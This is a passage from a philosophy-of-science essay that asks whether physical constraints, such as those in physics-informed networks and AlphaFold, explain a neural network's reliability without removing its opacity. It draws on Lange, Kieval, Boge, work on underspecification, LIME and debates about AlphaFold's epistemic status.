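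Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, used a network to look for a singularity in a fluid without friction or boundaries. Training reduced the mean squared residual to about 10⁻¹⁰, or a typical residual of about 10⁻⁵. They then converted the output into piecewise polynomials and used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges guaranteed to contain the true values, to bound the residual between the sample points as well. The bound on the largest residual was about 10⁻³, a hundred times the typical size. This bound applies to the polynomials, so it can be used without examining the network.

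Their work also shows that more constraints are not always better. They needed some hard and soft constraints to keep the training away from trivial solutions. But when they imposed a mirror symmetry that people often assume in this problem, the training consistently failed, so they dropped the symmetry and let the singularity travel along its axis.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called their result a promising candidate, but noted that nobody had rigorously shown it to be stable. On the same day, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that singularities can form in fluids with friction, a question that had been open for about 90 years. An internal AI system had produced the proof, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can therefore check the proof without knowing how the system found it.

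Networks may also be less necessary for these problems than they first seemed. Yang and colleagues recomputed one of the unstable singularities in the one-dimensional model in 13 seconds, while Wang and colleagues had needed about three hours for a less accurate result. But Yang and colleagues started from a blow-up rate, the number that fixes how fast the singularity forms, that the earlier studies had already worked out. For the next singularity in the series, Wang and colleagues had given a rate of 0.4703 with a residual of about 10⁻⁷, and Yang and colleagues used 0.4713. If the later figure is right, the earlier one was off in the third decimal place despite its small residual. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Wang and colleagues, confirms that the method's accuracy depends heavily on how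 stable the solution is.

### AlphaFold without its built-in geometry

Removing a constraint is another way to find out whether it explains a model's accuracy. Google DeepMind did something like this between two versions of AlphaFold.

In 2021, John Jumper and colleagues described AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. They designed part of the network around the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The network stores information about every pair of amino acids and repeatedly updates it using the other two sides of each triangle the pair belongs to. This encourages the distances to satisfy the inequality but doesn't guarantee that they will.

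The network's design enforces other geometry more firmly. Its last stage moves the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid piece, so the bond lengths and angles within that piece are correct by construction. The design also ensures that the prediction doesn't depend on which way the molecule is facing. Penalties in training only discouraged overlapping atoms and impossible bonds between neighbouring amino acids.

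AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, keeps the triangle updates but drops the rigid pieces, the built-in treatment of rotation and most of the geometric penalties. Its new last stage starts from a random cloud of atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. AlphaFold 3 handles many more kinds of molecule and predicts proteins more accurately, especially where antibodies bind to their targets. Abramson and colleagues mention that they had already removed most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's last stage with only a modest effect on accuracy.

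The drawback of the change is that AlphaFold 3 sometimes places atoms on top of one another or gives a molecule the wrong handedness, meaning that part of the molecule is a mirror image of the real one. In a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4 per cent of its predictions had the wrong handedness.

This suggests that the rigid pieces were not the main reason for AlphaFold 2's accuracy, though it isn't a controlled experiment, because the developers changed the training data and much else at the same time. It also doesn't count against the triangle updates, since both versions have them. The rigid pieces were true of real proteins and applied to every prediction, but they explain only why the bonds within each amino acid came out right. A protein can fold into a vast number of wrong shapes without distorting any of its amino acids, just as Gauker's leaf can land in many places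 without breaking the law of gravity.

### When a constraint explains accuracy

In the decay example, the constraint does what Carter wants. The engineers can explain why the output is accurate without knowing a single parameter. It is accurate because the quantity obeys the law, the residual is small at every time, and errors in this equation fade. The explanation also covers times when nobody has taken a measurement, as long as the law still holds and the residual is still small. This answers Duede's complaint that scientists can't tell where a network's good record will continue.

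Few networks in practical use meet all these conditions. Engineers usually know the residual only at sample points. Small errors grow in many of the systems people most want to predict, such as the weather, as they do in the cosine equation. Nobody has an equation whose residual would show whether a fold predicted by AlphaFold is right.

A constraint can still help when it guarantees nothing. A physics penalty may steer training away from most bad answers, and a built-in symmetry may let a network learn from less data. Engineers can test this by training the network with and without the constraint on the same data and comparing the errors on new cases. If the errors are about the same, the constraint doesn't explain the network's accuracy. If the constrained network does better, the constraint explains part of its success, but the engineers know this from test results, which Duede already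 allowed scientists to use as evidence.

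## Is the distinction between overcoming and eliminating coherent?

Someone can explain why a process is reliable without understanding how it works, so a black box can be overcome while it stays opaque. In the decay equation example, suppose the trained network returns 0.371 at *t* = 1, where the true value is about 0.368. The engineers know that the residual never exceeds 0.01 and that errors in this equation fade, so they can explain why the output is within about 0.006 of the truth. They can't explain why it is 0.371 and not 0.366, which depends on the network's parameters. A second network with different parameters might return 0.366, and the same explanation would apply to it.

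An explanation of reliability therefore covers a whole range of outputs at once and need not mention the steps that led to any of them. Some philosophers would say that an account without those steps explains nothing and only gives us a reason to expect the result. This matters for Carter, who dismisses black-box reliability arguments because they give such a reason without an explanation.

### Explaining a result without its mechanism

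Marc Lange's *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (2011) defends explanations that leave out the mechanism. His main example is Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on a submerged body equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. In the usual explanation, the force arises because pressure increases with depth, so the fluid pushes harder on the bottom of the body than on the top.

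Another derivation uses only the conservation of energy. Suppose someone slowly raises a body of mass *M* through a distance *d* by applying a force *F*. As the body rises, fluid of the same volume, with mass *m*, sinks by *d* to take its place. If there is no friction, the work done equals the change in gravitational energy:

*Fd* = *Mgd* − *mgd*, and therefore *F* = *Mg* − *mg*.

Without the fluid, lifting the body would take a force of *Mg*, so the fluid must supply the difference, *mg*, which is the weight of the displaced fluid. The derivation gives the right answer without describing how the fluid pushes.

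For Lange, whether it also explains the answer depends on why energy is conserved. Conservation might be a coincidence. Gravity would then conserve energy because of the law of gravity, and electrical forces because of their own law, with no common explanation, as when two people go to the same mall for unrelated reasons. Or conservation might be a constraint, meaning that any possible force would have had to conserve energy. To tell these apart, we ask whether energy would still have been conserved if there had been an additional kind of force.

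The pressure account assumes that the fluid is at rest, and a force that set the fluid circulating by itself would invalidate its calculation. Listing the actual forces establishes only that none of them happens to do this. If conservation is a constraint, it explains why no force could, because the circulating fluid would gain energy from nowhere.

Lange doesn't claim that conservation laws are constraints. Andersen (2017), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, describes Lange as leaving that question to physics, and accepts that his distinction marks a genuine difference. Many philosophers would object to the whole approach because they think all explanations are causal. They usually read Einstein as holding that only a theory of the underlying processes gives real understanding. They could say that the bound for the decay equation only guarantees accuracy. Even so, the bound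 gives the engineers more than a track record does, because it identifies the conditions on which the accuracy depends.

For a neural network, the matching question is whether a condition would have held whatever parameters training had found. A starting value that engineers have built into the network would have held. Building it in explains why the network gets that value right, and a list of the parameters would add nothing. A small residual is more like one of Lange's coincidences, because it depends on the parameters that training happened to find, and another run might have found worse ones. Once the engineers have checked the residual, they can use it to explain why the output is accurate, but they still can't explain why training made it small.

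The comparison is limited, because a constraint in this sense holds more firmly than an ordinary law of nature, while an engineer can remove a constraint from a network by deleting a line of code. Lange warns in *Explanations by Constraint* (2023) that physicists also use the word in other senses. But the reason for calling the energy derivation an explanation, that its result would have followed whichever of the possible mechanisms had been at work, applies to both kinds of constraint.

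The same paper contains an example from linguistics that is closer to what happens in training. Languages classify relatives differently. English, for instance, has two words for grandparents, while Swedish has four. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier (2012) scored the family terms of several hundred languages, and of a huge number of hypothetical systems, on how simple and how informative they were. Nearly all the actual languages came close to the best possible trade-off between the two. Kemp and Regier attribute this to pressure on languages to be easy to learn and useful. Local customs about marriage and residence may explain why a language has one good system rather than another.

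Neither the pressure nor the customs explain why no possible system does better on both scores. Lange points out that the causes pushing languages towards the limit don't set it. The limit would presumably still exist if people preferred clumsy languages. A hard constraint on a network is like this limit because it determines which outputs are possible. Training then selects one of those outputs, as pressures and customs select a language. How much the constraint explains depends on how good the outputs it allows are.

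### When the hidden details do not matter

This suggests a test for whether people have overcome a black box in a particular case. If every function that satisfies the known constraints is accurate enough, people can explain the network's reliability without knowing which one it computes. The decay equation passes because its error bound covers every such function. If only some of the functions are accurate enough, the network's reliability depends on which one training selected, which is part of what remains opaque.

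Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 functions, of which 45 are accurate enough. The chance of getting an accurate one is 4.5 per cent. The engineers then add constraints that rule out 950 of the inaccurate functions. If training is equally likely to produce any of the 50 that remain, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

But training may not draw evenly. Suppose it is nine times as likely to settle on each bad function as on each good one. The chance of an accurate function is then

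45 / (45 + 9 × 5) = 50 per cent.

The engineers know the same constraints in both cases. If they cite those constraints to explain why the network is right 90 per cent of the time, they are also assuming something about training that the constraints don't establish.

Real training can favour bad functions in this way. For example, Andersen and Matsubara's network learned an almost flat output for a fast wave.

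Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2019), in *Physics-informed neural networks*, report that their method predicts well if the equation is well posed and has a unique solution, the network is flexible enough, and there are enough collocation points. A unique solution helps because only the right answer can then satisfy the equation everywhere. But they add that no theorem guarantees that training will reach the lowest possible loss. They can explain why the right answer would have a low loss, but they rely on experience to claim that training finds it.

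The percentages in the invented example describe the training procedure. Any one trained network is either among the 45 or among the five, and engineers can test it. Suppose every accurate function passes the test, but only one in ten of the inaccurate ones does. Even if training is nine times as likely to produce each inaccurate function as each accurate one, a network that passes has about a 91 per cent chance of being accurate. That may be a good reason to use it, but the constraints alone would have given it only an even chance.

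Engineers could also study training itself. They would only need to establish that it doesn't favour the bad functions, not which function a network had learned. This would reduce the opacity of the process without eliminating it, and would let them explain the 90 per cent. So overcoming opacity is different from reducing it, but people may have to reduce it somewhat before they can overcome it. This doesn't settle whether an explanation with a gap in it is enough for justification.

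### If the details do not matter, are they relevant?

The cases that pass the test face an objection. By Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to someone only if there is some relevant element of it that they don't know. If the constraints are enough to establish that the output is accurate, perhaps the parameters are no longer relevant. The engineers would then know everything relevant, and would have eliminated the opacity. Overcoming a black box without eliminating it would be impossible, because any constraints strong enough to overcome it would also eliminate it.

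The answer depends on what the elements must be relevant to. Duede counts a factor as relevant if scientists need it to license a claim, and on that definition the objection succeeds. Durán argues similarly that if researchers need only the information that helps to justify a result, it is doubtful that computer simulations are opaque in any interesting sense.

Carter, however, follows Zednik in counting as relevant whatever helps to explain the output. The parameters are therefore still relevant, because they explain why the network returned 0.371 and not 0.366. The engineers still don't know how the parameters produce the output. On the draft's definitions, then, the distinction is coherent.

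The drawback is that ignorance of something relevant is no longer necessarily a reason for distrust. Carter introduces the problem by writing that not knowing all the relevant elements "calls into question the reliability" of a network's outputs. But that doesn't follow if an element can be relevant merely because it explains a harmless difference in the third decimal place. Opacity gives people a reason to doubt an output when the output's accuracy may depend on the part they can't see.

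### The argument from transparency

After arguing from the analogy with imagination, Carter adds in the draft that constraints improve all three of Creel's kinds of transparency. Carter reasons that "the more transparent the model, the less opaque the model," and concludes that constraints let people overcome the model's black-box features.

The argument from transparency is that constraints reduce opacity. If overcoming opacity meant only reducing it, overcoming and eliminating would differ only in degree. But the draft has already defined overcoming as being able to explain reliability, and it offers the argument from transparency only to "buttress" the main one. The argument is best read as a separate one that the distinction doesn't depend on.

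It also gives the main argument little support. Learning more about a model can be a reason to trust it less, as with the network that associated dumbbells with arms. Carter mentions that a developer might "constrain" a model by installing cheap hardware that slows it down. Knowing about the hardware increases run transparency, in Creel's sense, but doesn't help explain why the outputs are correct.

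It isn't clear that constraints make networks much more transparent. The developers of Carter's one-city weather model know what data they used, but they would have known that too if they had used data from the whole state. Engineers who add an equation to the loss know what guides the training, but they also know the training procedure for an unconstrained network, since they chose it.

A better argument draws on Creel, who notes that people can know which class an algorithm belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself. A hard constraint gives engineers this sort of knowledge about what the network has learned. For example, they may know that its output must start at 1, or that the flow it describes can't create fluid. This is a modest gain in functional transparency, and unlike knowledge of the hardware, it can help explain why the output is accurate.

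The case for structural transparency, meaning knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, is the weakest of the three because it seems to rest on two misreadings. One confuses the weights of the loss terms with the network's own weights. Creel means the network's own weights when she says that access to the weights can make a small network structurally transparent.

Raissi and colleagues used a network with five layers of 100 units each, and more than 30,000 parameters, to solve a version of the Schrödinger equation, which describes quantum systems. The loss had three equally weighted parts, for the starting values, the edges of the region and the equation itself. A reader can learn the three loss weights from the formula, but not the values of the network's parameters.

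*Impact of Loss Weight and Model Complexity on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) treats loss weighting and network complexity as separate matters, and notes that many studies combine the parts of the loss without explicit weights. In some newer methods, users don't choose the loss weights, because training adjusts them along with the network's parameters, using a separate loss weight for each training point. Engineers can print the parameters of any network they have trained, so they don't need a constraint to gain access to them.

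The other apparent slip is Carter's suggestion that constraints might reduce large models "to a size that allows us to know each instantiation of the algorithm." It draws on a remark by Raissi and colleagues that prior knowledge can cut "the space of admissible solutions to a manageable size." Their example is an incompressible fluid, for which engineers can discard any flow that doesn't conserve mass. This leaves fewer possible flows, but the network is as large as before, because a penalty in the loss removes no parameters. Raissi and colleagues say the network needs enough capacity to represent a complicated solution. Similarly, fixing the width of the nursery door rules out many scenes, but Imogen doesn't need fewer neurons to picture the ones that remain.

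Carter puts the point about size cautiously, and a later version of the draft could correct both slips without giving up its thesis. The smaller set of solutions is still important because going from 1,000 candidates to 50 leaves fewer ways for the network to be wrong. An explanation of reliability needs that reduction, even though it doesn't make the network easier to read.

### Kieval's indirect characterization

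Kieval gives a more careful account of what theory can contribute to an opaque network. He asks when scientists can treat a network as a representation of part of the world and draw conclusions about that part from it. Scientists interpret the parts of a traditional model using what they already know. In a simple disease model, for instance, one number might stand for the rate of infection. Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord call this *characterization*, and count it among five things scientists need before a model can justify their conclusions.

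People who use deep networks usually skip this step. They take the network's prediction and infer that the world is that way. Researchers can look for meaningful features inside the network afterwards, but Kieval thinks this mainly explains the network. It doesn't necessarily give scientists a model they can use to reason about the world.

Kieval suggests that engineers can supply part of what is missing before training starts, by basing the network's architecture on theory. His example is AlphaFold 2, whose designers used the triangle inequality to guide what the network learned, without interpreting individual parameters as distances in a protein. He calls this *indirect characterization*. It gives scientists what he calls defeasible warrant, a reason that further evidence could defeat, for thinking that the network has learned something general about proteins, even though what it learned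 stays largely inaccessible. A generic architecture, chosen without regard to the subject, gives them a weaker reason.

Kieval's account is close to overcoming opacity without eliminating it, because he doesn't claim that theory makes the network transparent. He also requires engineers to understand how a given design affects learning, which they find out largely by experimenting with networks. The resulting justification is "always inductive, local, and provisional."

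He also has a better account of what a constraint does. He describes architectural choices as building in *preferences* among the functions a network might learn, so they can affect which functions training tends to select as well as which are available. If a design made training nine times as likely to settle on each accurate function as on each inaccurate one, the chance of success in the invented example would rise from 90 to about 99 per cent, even though all five inaccurate functions would still be possible. Carter mentions only that constraints make the set of solutions smaller.

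However, engineers can know that a design fits the theory without knowing how strongly it affects the draw, or even whether it favours the accurate functions. AlphaFold 3 became more accurate after its developers removed much of the built-in geometry, so a constraint can be true and well motivated but contribute little. Theory gives engineers a reason to expect a benefit, but they have to compare designs to confirm it.

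Carter also can't simply adopt Kieval's conclusion. Kieval wants to distinguish networks that represent the world from those that merely predict it accurately. Someone who only wants to rely on the predictions may be satisfied with a network that merely predicts, if they have good evidence that it is accurate.

### How a network learns and what it learns

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of a network's opacity. One concerns *how* it learns, meaning how training on data changes the function it computes. The other concerns *what* it learns, meaning the features of the data that make its predictions successful. Boge argues that these are independent because researchers can investigate either while ignoring the other.

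Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, for example, studied *how* some networks learn by measuring how much information each layer carried about the input and the desired output. They found that training went through two phases. The inputs were patterns of dots on a sphere, and it didn't matter what the dots stood for.

Chang and colleagues studied what a network had learned about a hypothetical new particle. They reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to distinguish it from the background, and measured how far the network's performance fell. The network could no longer find one version of the particle, but it still had some success with another until they also removed information about a quantity related to the angles at which particles came out. They learned which physical quantities the network had relied on without following how its parameters changed.

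If the engineers with the 50 candidates knew enough about what their network had learned, they could tell whether it was one of the 45 accurate functions. Knowing how training selects a function would let them work out the odds that it was. They could do without both kinds of knowledge only if all 50 functions were accurate.

When a network solves the decay equation, the engineers know from the theory what it should learn, and a bound on the residual establishes that it has learned something close enough. They may still have no idea how training arrived at the network's parameters, so the opacity that remains is mostly about *how* it learned. Boge thinks computer simulations are also free of opacity about *what* has been learned, because scientists put their understanding of the target into the program instead of leaving the program to discover patterns in data. In this respect, a physics-informed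 network that solves a known equation is more like a simulation than like most deep networks. This helps explain why Carter's proposal works so well for it, since Duede already allows scientists to rely on simulations whose steps they can't follow.

With AlphaFold, both kinds remain. The triangle updates don't show which patterns in an amino acid sequence lead AlphaFold to place two amino acids side by side. Researchers who examined the original AlphaFold found that it used information about smaller structures within the protein, so they understood some of what it had learned, but far from all of it.

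Boge is mainly concerned with whether scientists can use a network to understand the world, and thinks ignorance of what the network has learned is the greater obstacle. This ignorance can also hide unreliability. The medical networks that classified diseases from annotations in the margins had learned the wrong thing, and confirming that their architecture respected some true fact about anatomy would not have revealed the mistake. Constraints do most to rule out such mistakes when a theory already specifies what the network should learn, but scientists often turn to deep learning because they have no such theory.

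## Is a partly explained process justified?

People can often explain only part of why an opaque process succeeds. Imogen, for instance, can cite her measurements but not whatever made the imagined door swing. If constraints explain part of the process's reliability and nobody can explain the rest, it isn't obvious that people are entitled to rely on its output.

### When the unexplained part does the work

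The unexplained part may be what makes the process succeed. Machine-learning researchers have studied this possibility as *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. The models may share the same design and data and differ only in something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training.

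To see how much this matters, they trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test pictures, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

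They found the same thing in networks that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two networks that differed only in their seeds gave similarly trustworthy probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data. For a fifth type, absent from that data, their probabilities differed markedly.

The problem persists in newer models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, retrained a speech-recognition model six times from identical starting parameters. On new recordings from the collection used in training, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on the first collection did worst on the second. A larger and more varied training set reduced but didn't remove the random seed's effect on the gaps between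 demographic groups.

This is awkward for Carter in the same way as the failures on the convection equation. The copies share every constraint, so if a clinic happens to install a retinal network that works with its new camera, the constraints don't explain why that copy succeeded where another would have failed.

One reply is that the unexplained part must be tracking something real, or its success would be a miracle. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) defend a version of this argument for systems such as AlphaFold 2. The argument may well explain why all 50 image networks succeed on ordinary pictures. But they succeed equally well on those, so we can't tell from that success which of them has learned what matters for pixelated pictures.

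A better reply is to add constraints. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour the wrong solution. In one such case, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions, and any network that did well on those pictures would have tended to do the same. In an underspecified problem, a good solution is among the candidates, but nothing in the training favours it. A suitable constraint can favour it, and D'Amour and colleagues found that adding one need not reduce accuracy on ordinary tests.

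Some climate models use a neural network to stand in for small-scale processes such as cloud formation. Each small error feeds into the next step of the simulation, so a network that performs acceptably at first can still fail later. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) reports that the smallest network did reasonably well on stored data but kept the simulation stable for only two months, while simulations with larger networks ran for ten years. In *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024), networks without constraints on cloud physics had acceptable errors in the first month, but within months their temperature errors could exceed 10 degrees Celsius.

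Some choices make less difference. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) compared networks based on the winning designs in a public competition and found that they had very similar biases, both on stored data and in a running climate model. So engineers can't assume either that equally good models will diverge or that they won't.

They also need more than one run to find out whether a constraint helped. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add variation between seeds to a standard comparison of two methods. Suppose each method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

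√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points.

If one method leads by a single point, there is about a 24 per cent chance that the other is really better, even with unlimited test cases. Engineers who train one network with a constraint and one without could easily mistake a lucky random seed for the effect of the constraint.

### When more detail misleads

An account of part of a process can also give people too much confidence in the whole. Epidemiologists often know that something causes a disease without knowing the steps in between. DiMarco (2020), in *Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation*, argues that filling in some of those steps may mislead scientists about how *stable* the cause is, meaning how far its effect would persist in other circumstances. DiMarco uses the term "wishful intelligibility" for the mistake of misjudging the limits of some feature of an explanation,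 and thinks this is sometimes a reason to prefer an explanation that leaves those steps out.

Suppose a new filter on a town's water supply reduces stomach illness, and a laboratory then discovers that it removes a particular parasite. Suppose also that the filter clogs unless the water is fairly clear. The laboratory's finding correctly explains the filter's success in the first town, but it may lead officials in other towns to expect the filter to work wherever the parasite is found, and to overlook how muddy their own water is. If they had known only that the filter worked in one town, they might have tested their water first.

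A physical equation can have the same effect on people who use a neural network. *Physics-Constrained Learning of Dose-Dependent Spectral Degradation in Metal–Organic Frameworks* (2026) used a physics-informed network to study how an electron beam damages a porous material. The network satisfied its equation with a typical error of about 0.00001, but it accounted for only 0.6 and 2.7 per cent of the variation in two of the measured features. The researchers think the data constrained those features too weakly, so the equation dominated. Someone told only that the network obeyed the physics would probably have expected a much better fit.

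The constraint was still useful. Two models without it matched all nine measurements perfectly but made physically impossible predictions outside the measured range, while the constrained network stayed within the limits. So the equation explains why the network's predictions were physically possible, but not why they should be accurate.

The best answer to DiMarco's worry is to include the limits in the explanation. The error bound for the decay equation already comes with a list of the conditions under which it holds. Someone who says only that the network "respects physics" has no such list and risks wishful intelligibility. Leaving the process unexplained isn't always safer, either, since nothing in the retinal networks' record on four cameras indicated a problem with the fifth.

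### Explanations added afterwards

Engineers choose a constraint before training, but many explanations of neural networks are produced afterward. LIME, an influential tool for producing them, explains one output at a time. If a network rejects a loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each one through the network, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula indicates which features of the application made the most difference.

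The network itself doesn't use this formula. Boris Babic and colleagues therefore call such explanations "fool's gold" and object that they rationalise a network's output without showing how it came about. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The explanatory model calculates its answers differently from the network.
2. It also sometimes gives different answers.
3. A model with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding of the network.
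4. So explanations of this kind don't provide much understanding.

The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because many good scientific models have both faults. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. No gas is like this, and the law's predictions are slightly wrong even in ordinary conditions. Yet students who learn the law understand something about why pressure rises when a gas is heated.

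Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in similar ways. Suppose a network refuses a loan to anyone who earns less than £30,000 or owes more than £20,000. An applicant earns £29,000 and owes nothing. Small changes to the debt make no difference, so LIME treats debt as irrelevant, although a large enough debt would also have led to a refusal. This is false as a description of the network, but it shows the applicant that income is the thing worth changing.

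This shows that an explanation can be useful without being completely accurate, but not that any particular explanation is good. Physicists know fairly well when the ideal gas law fails, whereas people who use LIME may not know how far its formula holds for a given network. Fleisher acknowledges that tools sometimes disagree about which features mattered, and thinks scientists should judge these explanations by the same standards as other models.

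*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reviews the evidence on both sides. In one experiment that supports the critics, the explanations looked reassuring even for untrained networks. In another, explanations that gave no information about the recommendation produced about as much reported trust as genuine ones. On the other side, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced it. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

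The radiologists' results are a good reason to use the highlighting, but they are only a record of success. They show that the explanations help people make better decisions, but not that the explanations describe the network correctly. Hatherley and colleagues accept this limit because they don't think one method has to solve the whole problem of opacity. Carter, who dismisses arguments from a record of success, can't accept it as readily.

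Explanations that appeal to constraints are less open to the charge of rationalisation, since engineers can show that the constraints were part of the training. But developers are still rationalising if they credit the physics for a network's success without checking that it made a difference.

A true explanation may also be a reason for distrust. LIME showed that a network for telling wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. People then understood the network better and had good reason to stop using it.

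### From a good rate to a single case

Even if these difficulties are dealt with and people know that a process is right 99 per cent of the time, they may still wonder what they can conclude about a particular output. Daria Zakharova raises this question about AlphaFold in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. By 2024, AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and most scientists who use the predictions don't check them by experiment. Zakharova argues that the following three claims are all plausible but can't all be true.

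1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed isn't scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

The second claim allows for some unconfirmed predictions. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its path. But nobody knows a general principle of protein folding from which AlphaFold's predictions follow. If AlphaFold has learned one, it is hidden in the network's parameters.

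Zakharova thinks a high success rate can't replace that principle. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets knows that it is very unlikely to win, but can't know from the odds alone that it will lose. Scientists may know that paracetamol usually reduces fever without knowing that it will do so for a particular patient. And if a "science guru" had a good record of predicting future discoveries, we wouldn't treat each new prediction as scientific knowledge or give the guru a Nobel Prize for it.

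Zakharova keeps the first two claims and gives up the third, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks science as a whole can know things that no individual scientist knows. On Bird's account, something counts as scientific knowledge if it can be stated as a claim, science has ways of filtering out falsehoods, and people or institutions can use it in further work. Zakharova thinks AlphaFold's hidden principle meets these conditions, even though nobody can read it.

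This solution works only if the network contains such a principle. Zakharova assumes that it does for the sake of argument, but admits that AlphaFold may instead rely on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. If so, its predictions don't follow from a principle of folding, and under the second claim they don't count as knowledge. It is also hard to see how a principle that nobody can state passes Bird's filter, since scientists have tested only its consequences.

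A less radical option is to weaken the second claim, so that predictions can count as knowledge if they come from enough data by a method that filters out errors. Zakharova replies that this shows only that the outputs are reliable, which we already knew. That may be a fair objection about knowledge, but Carter asks only whether people are justified in relying on an output, and reliability may be most of what they need for that.

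The lottery comparison is also less damaging than it looks. The ticket holder would expect to lose whether or not the ticket was going to win, because the odds contain no information about this ticket. AlphaFold's prediction depends on the protein's amino acid sequence, and it would probably have predicted something else for a protein with a very different shape. In this respect AlphaFold is more like a thermometer than a lottery. Mr Truetemp is in the same position after a year of checking.

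This reply doesn't answer one version of the problem. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a lender whose model refuses someone a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, who discussed such cases in 2022, called this a "crisis of justifiability".

Suppose a lender uses one of two models that answer only yes or no, and each is correct for 90 per cent of the same applicants. Whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is right, and since they are equally accurate overall, each must be right in half of the disagreements. The lender's model is therefore no better than a coin toss for applicants on whom the two disagree, despite its 90 per cent accuracy overall. Learning of a disagreement gives the lender a defeater, a reason to doubt its model's answer that it could not have found in the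 overall rate.

The same calculation can also strengthen the case for an output. If the two models disagree about 10 per cent of applicants, each is wrong about half of that group, or 5 per cent of all applicants. Since each model is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants overall, both must be wrong about another 5 per cent. Where they agree, they are right 85 times out of 90, or about 94 per cent of the time. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of reoffending predictions, uses a related measure of how consistently models trained on different samples give the same answer about one person. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) finds that equally accurate forecasting models can also predict different paths over time.

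### Is this a double standard?

A defender of opaque models may say that nobody applies such strict standards elsewhere. Doctors have long used paracetamol without knowing exactly how it reduces fever. Human experts often can't explain how they reached a judgement, and when they do, their explanation may not match their actual reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues, who borrow this last point from John Zerilli and colleagues, see no reason to hold a network's explanations to a higher standard.

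Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about causes. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) contrasts two positions. On the *mechanistic stance*, scientists may infer that one thing causes another only if they have identified the mechanism. On the *black box stance*, they can and should go by their evidence without worrying about mechanisms. If the mechanistic stance were right, doctors would not have been justified in concluding that a drug worked until they knew how it worked.

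The comparison with drugs works where the evidence is similar. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients at random and compare them with the rest. Later patients get the same chemical, and doctors can report side effects after it goes on sale. A hospital could test a diagnostic network in much the same way, by randomly assigning some patients to doctors who use it, comparing the results, and watching for mistakes afterwards. If the patients and equipment stayed much the same, not knowing how the network works would be no more of an obstacle than not knowing how paracetamol works.

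The evidence for a network is often unlike the evidence for a drug. Most tests of a network measure how well it predicts outcomes in old data, whereas a drug trial measures what happens when doctors act. A network's accuracy on old data may not show what will happen when a hospital uses it, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* describes a tension between epidemiologists' strict rules for inferring causes and the "see-what-works spirit" of machine learning, and adds that machine learning owes some of its success to its irreverence toward such rules.

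Feedback may be missing as well. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan. A judge who keeps someone in prison because of a risk score doesn't learn what that person would have done if released. Errors in one direction go undetected, so a long period of use adds less evidence than it seems to.

Engineers who repeat the same training may get a network that behaves differently on unfamiliar data, as Ginjala and colleagues did, whereas a factory that repeats the same process makes very nearly the same drug. So a hospital that tests one network and then installs a retrained version, rather than an exact copy, has not tested the network it is using.

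A radiologist reading images from an unfamiliar scanner can also notice that something looks wrong and ask a colleague, whereas a network may answer as confidently as usual. This is an advantage only for experts who do notice, and those who never learn of their mistakes can be confident and wrong for years. For such experts, the charge of a double standard may be correct, but the right response would be to trust them less rather than to trust networks more.

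### Is justification all or nothing?

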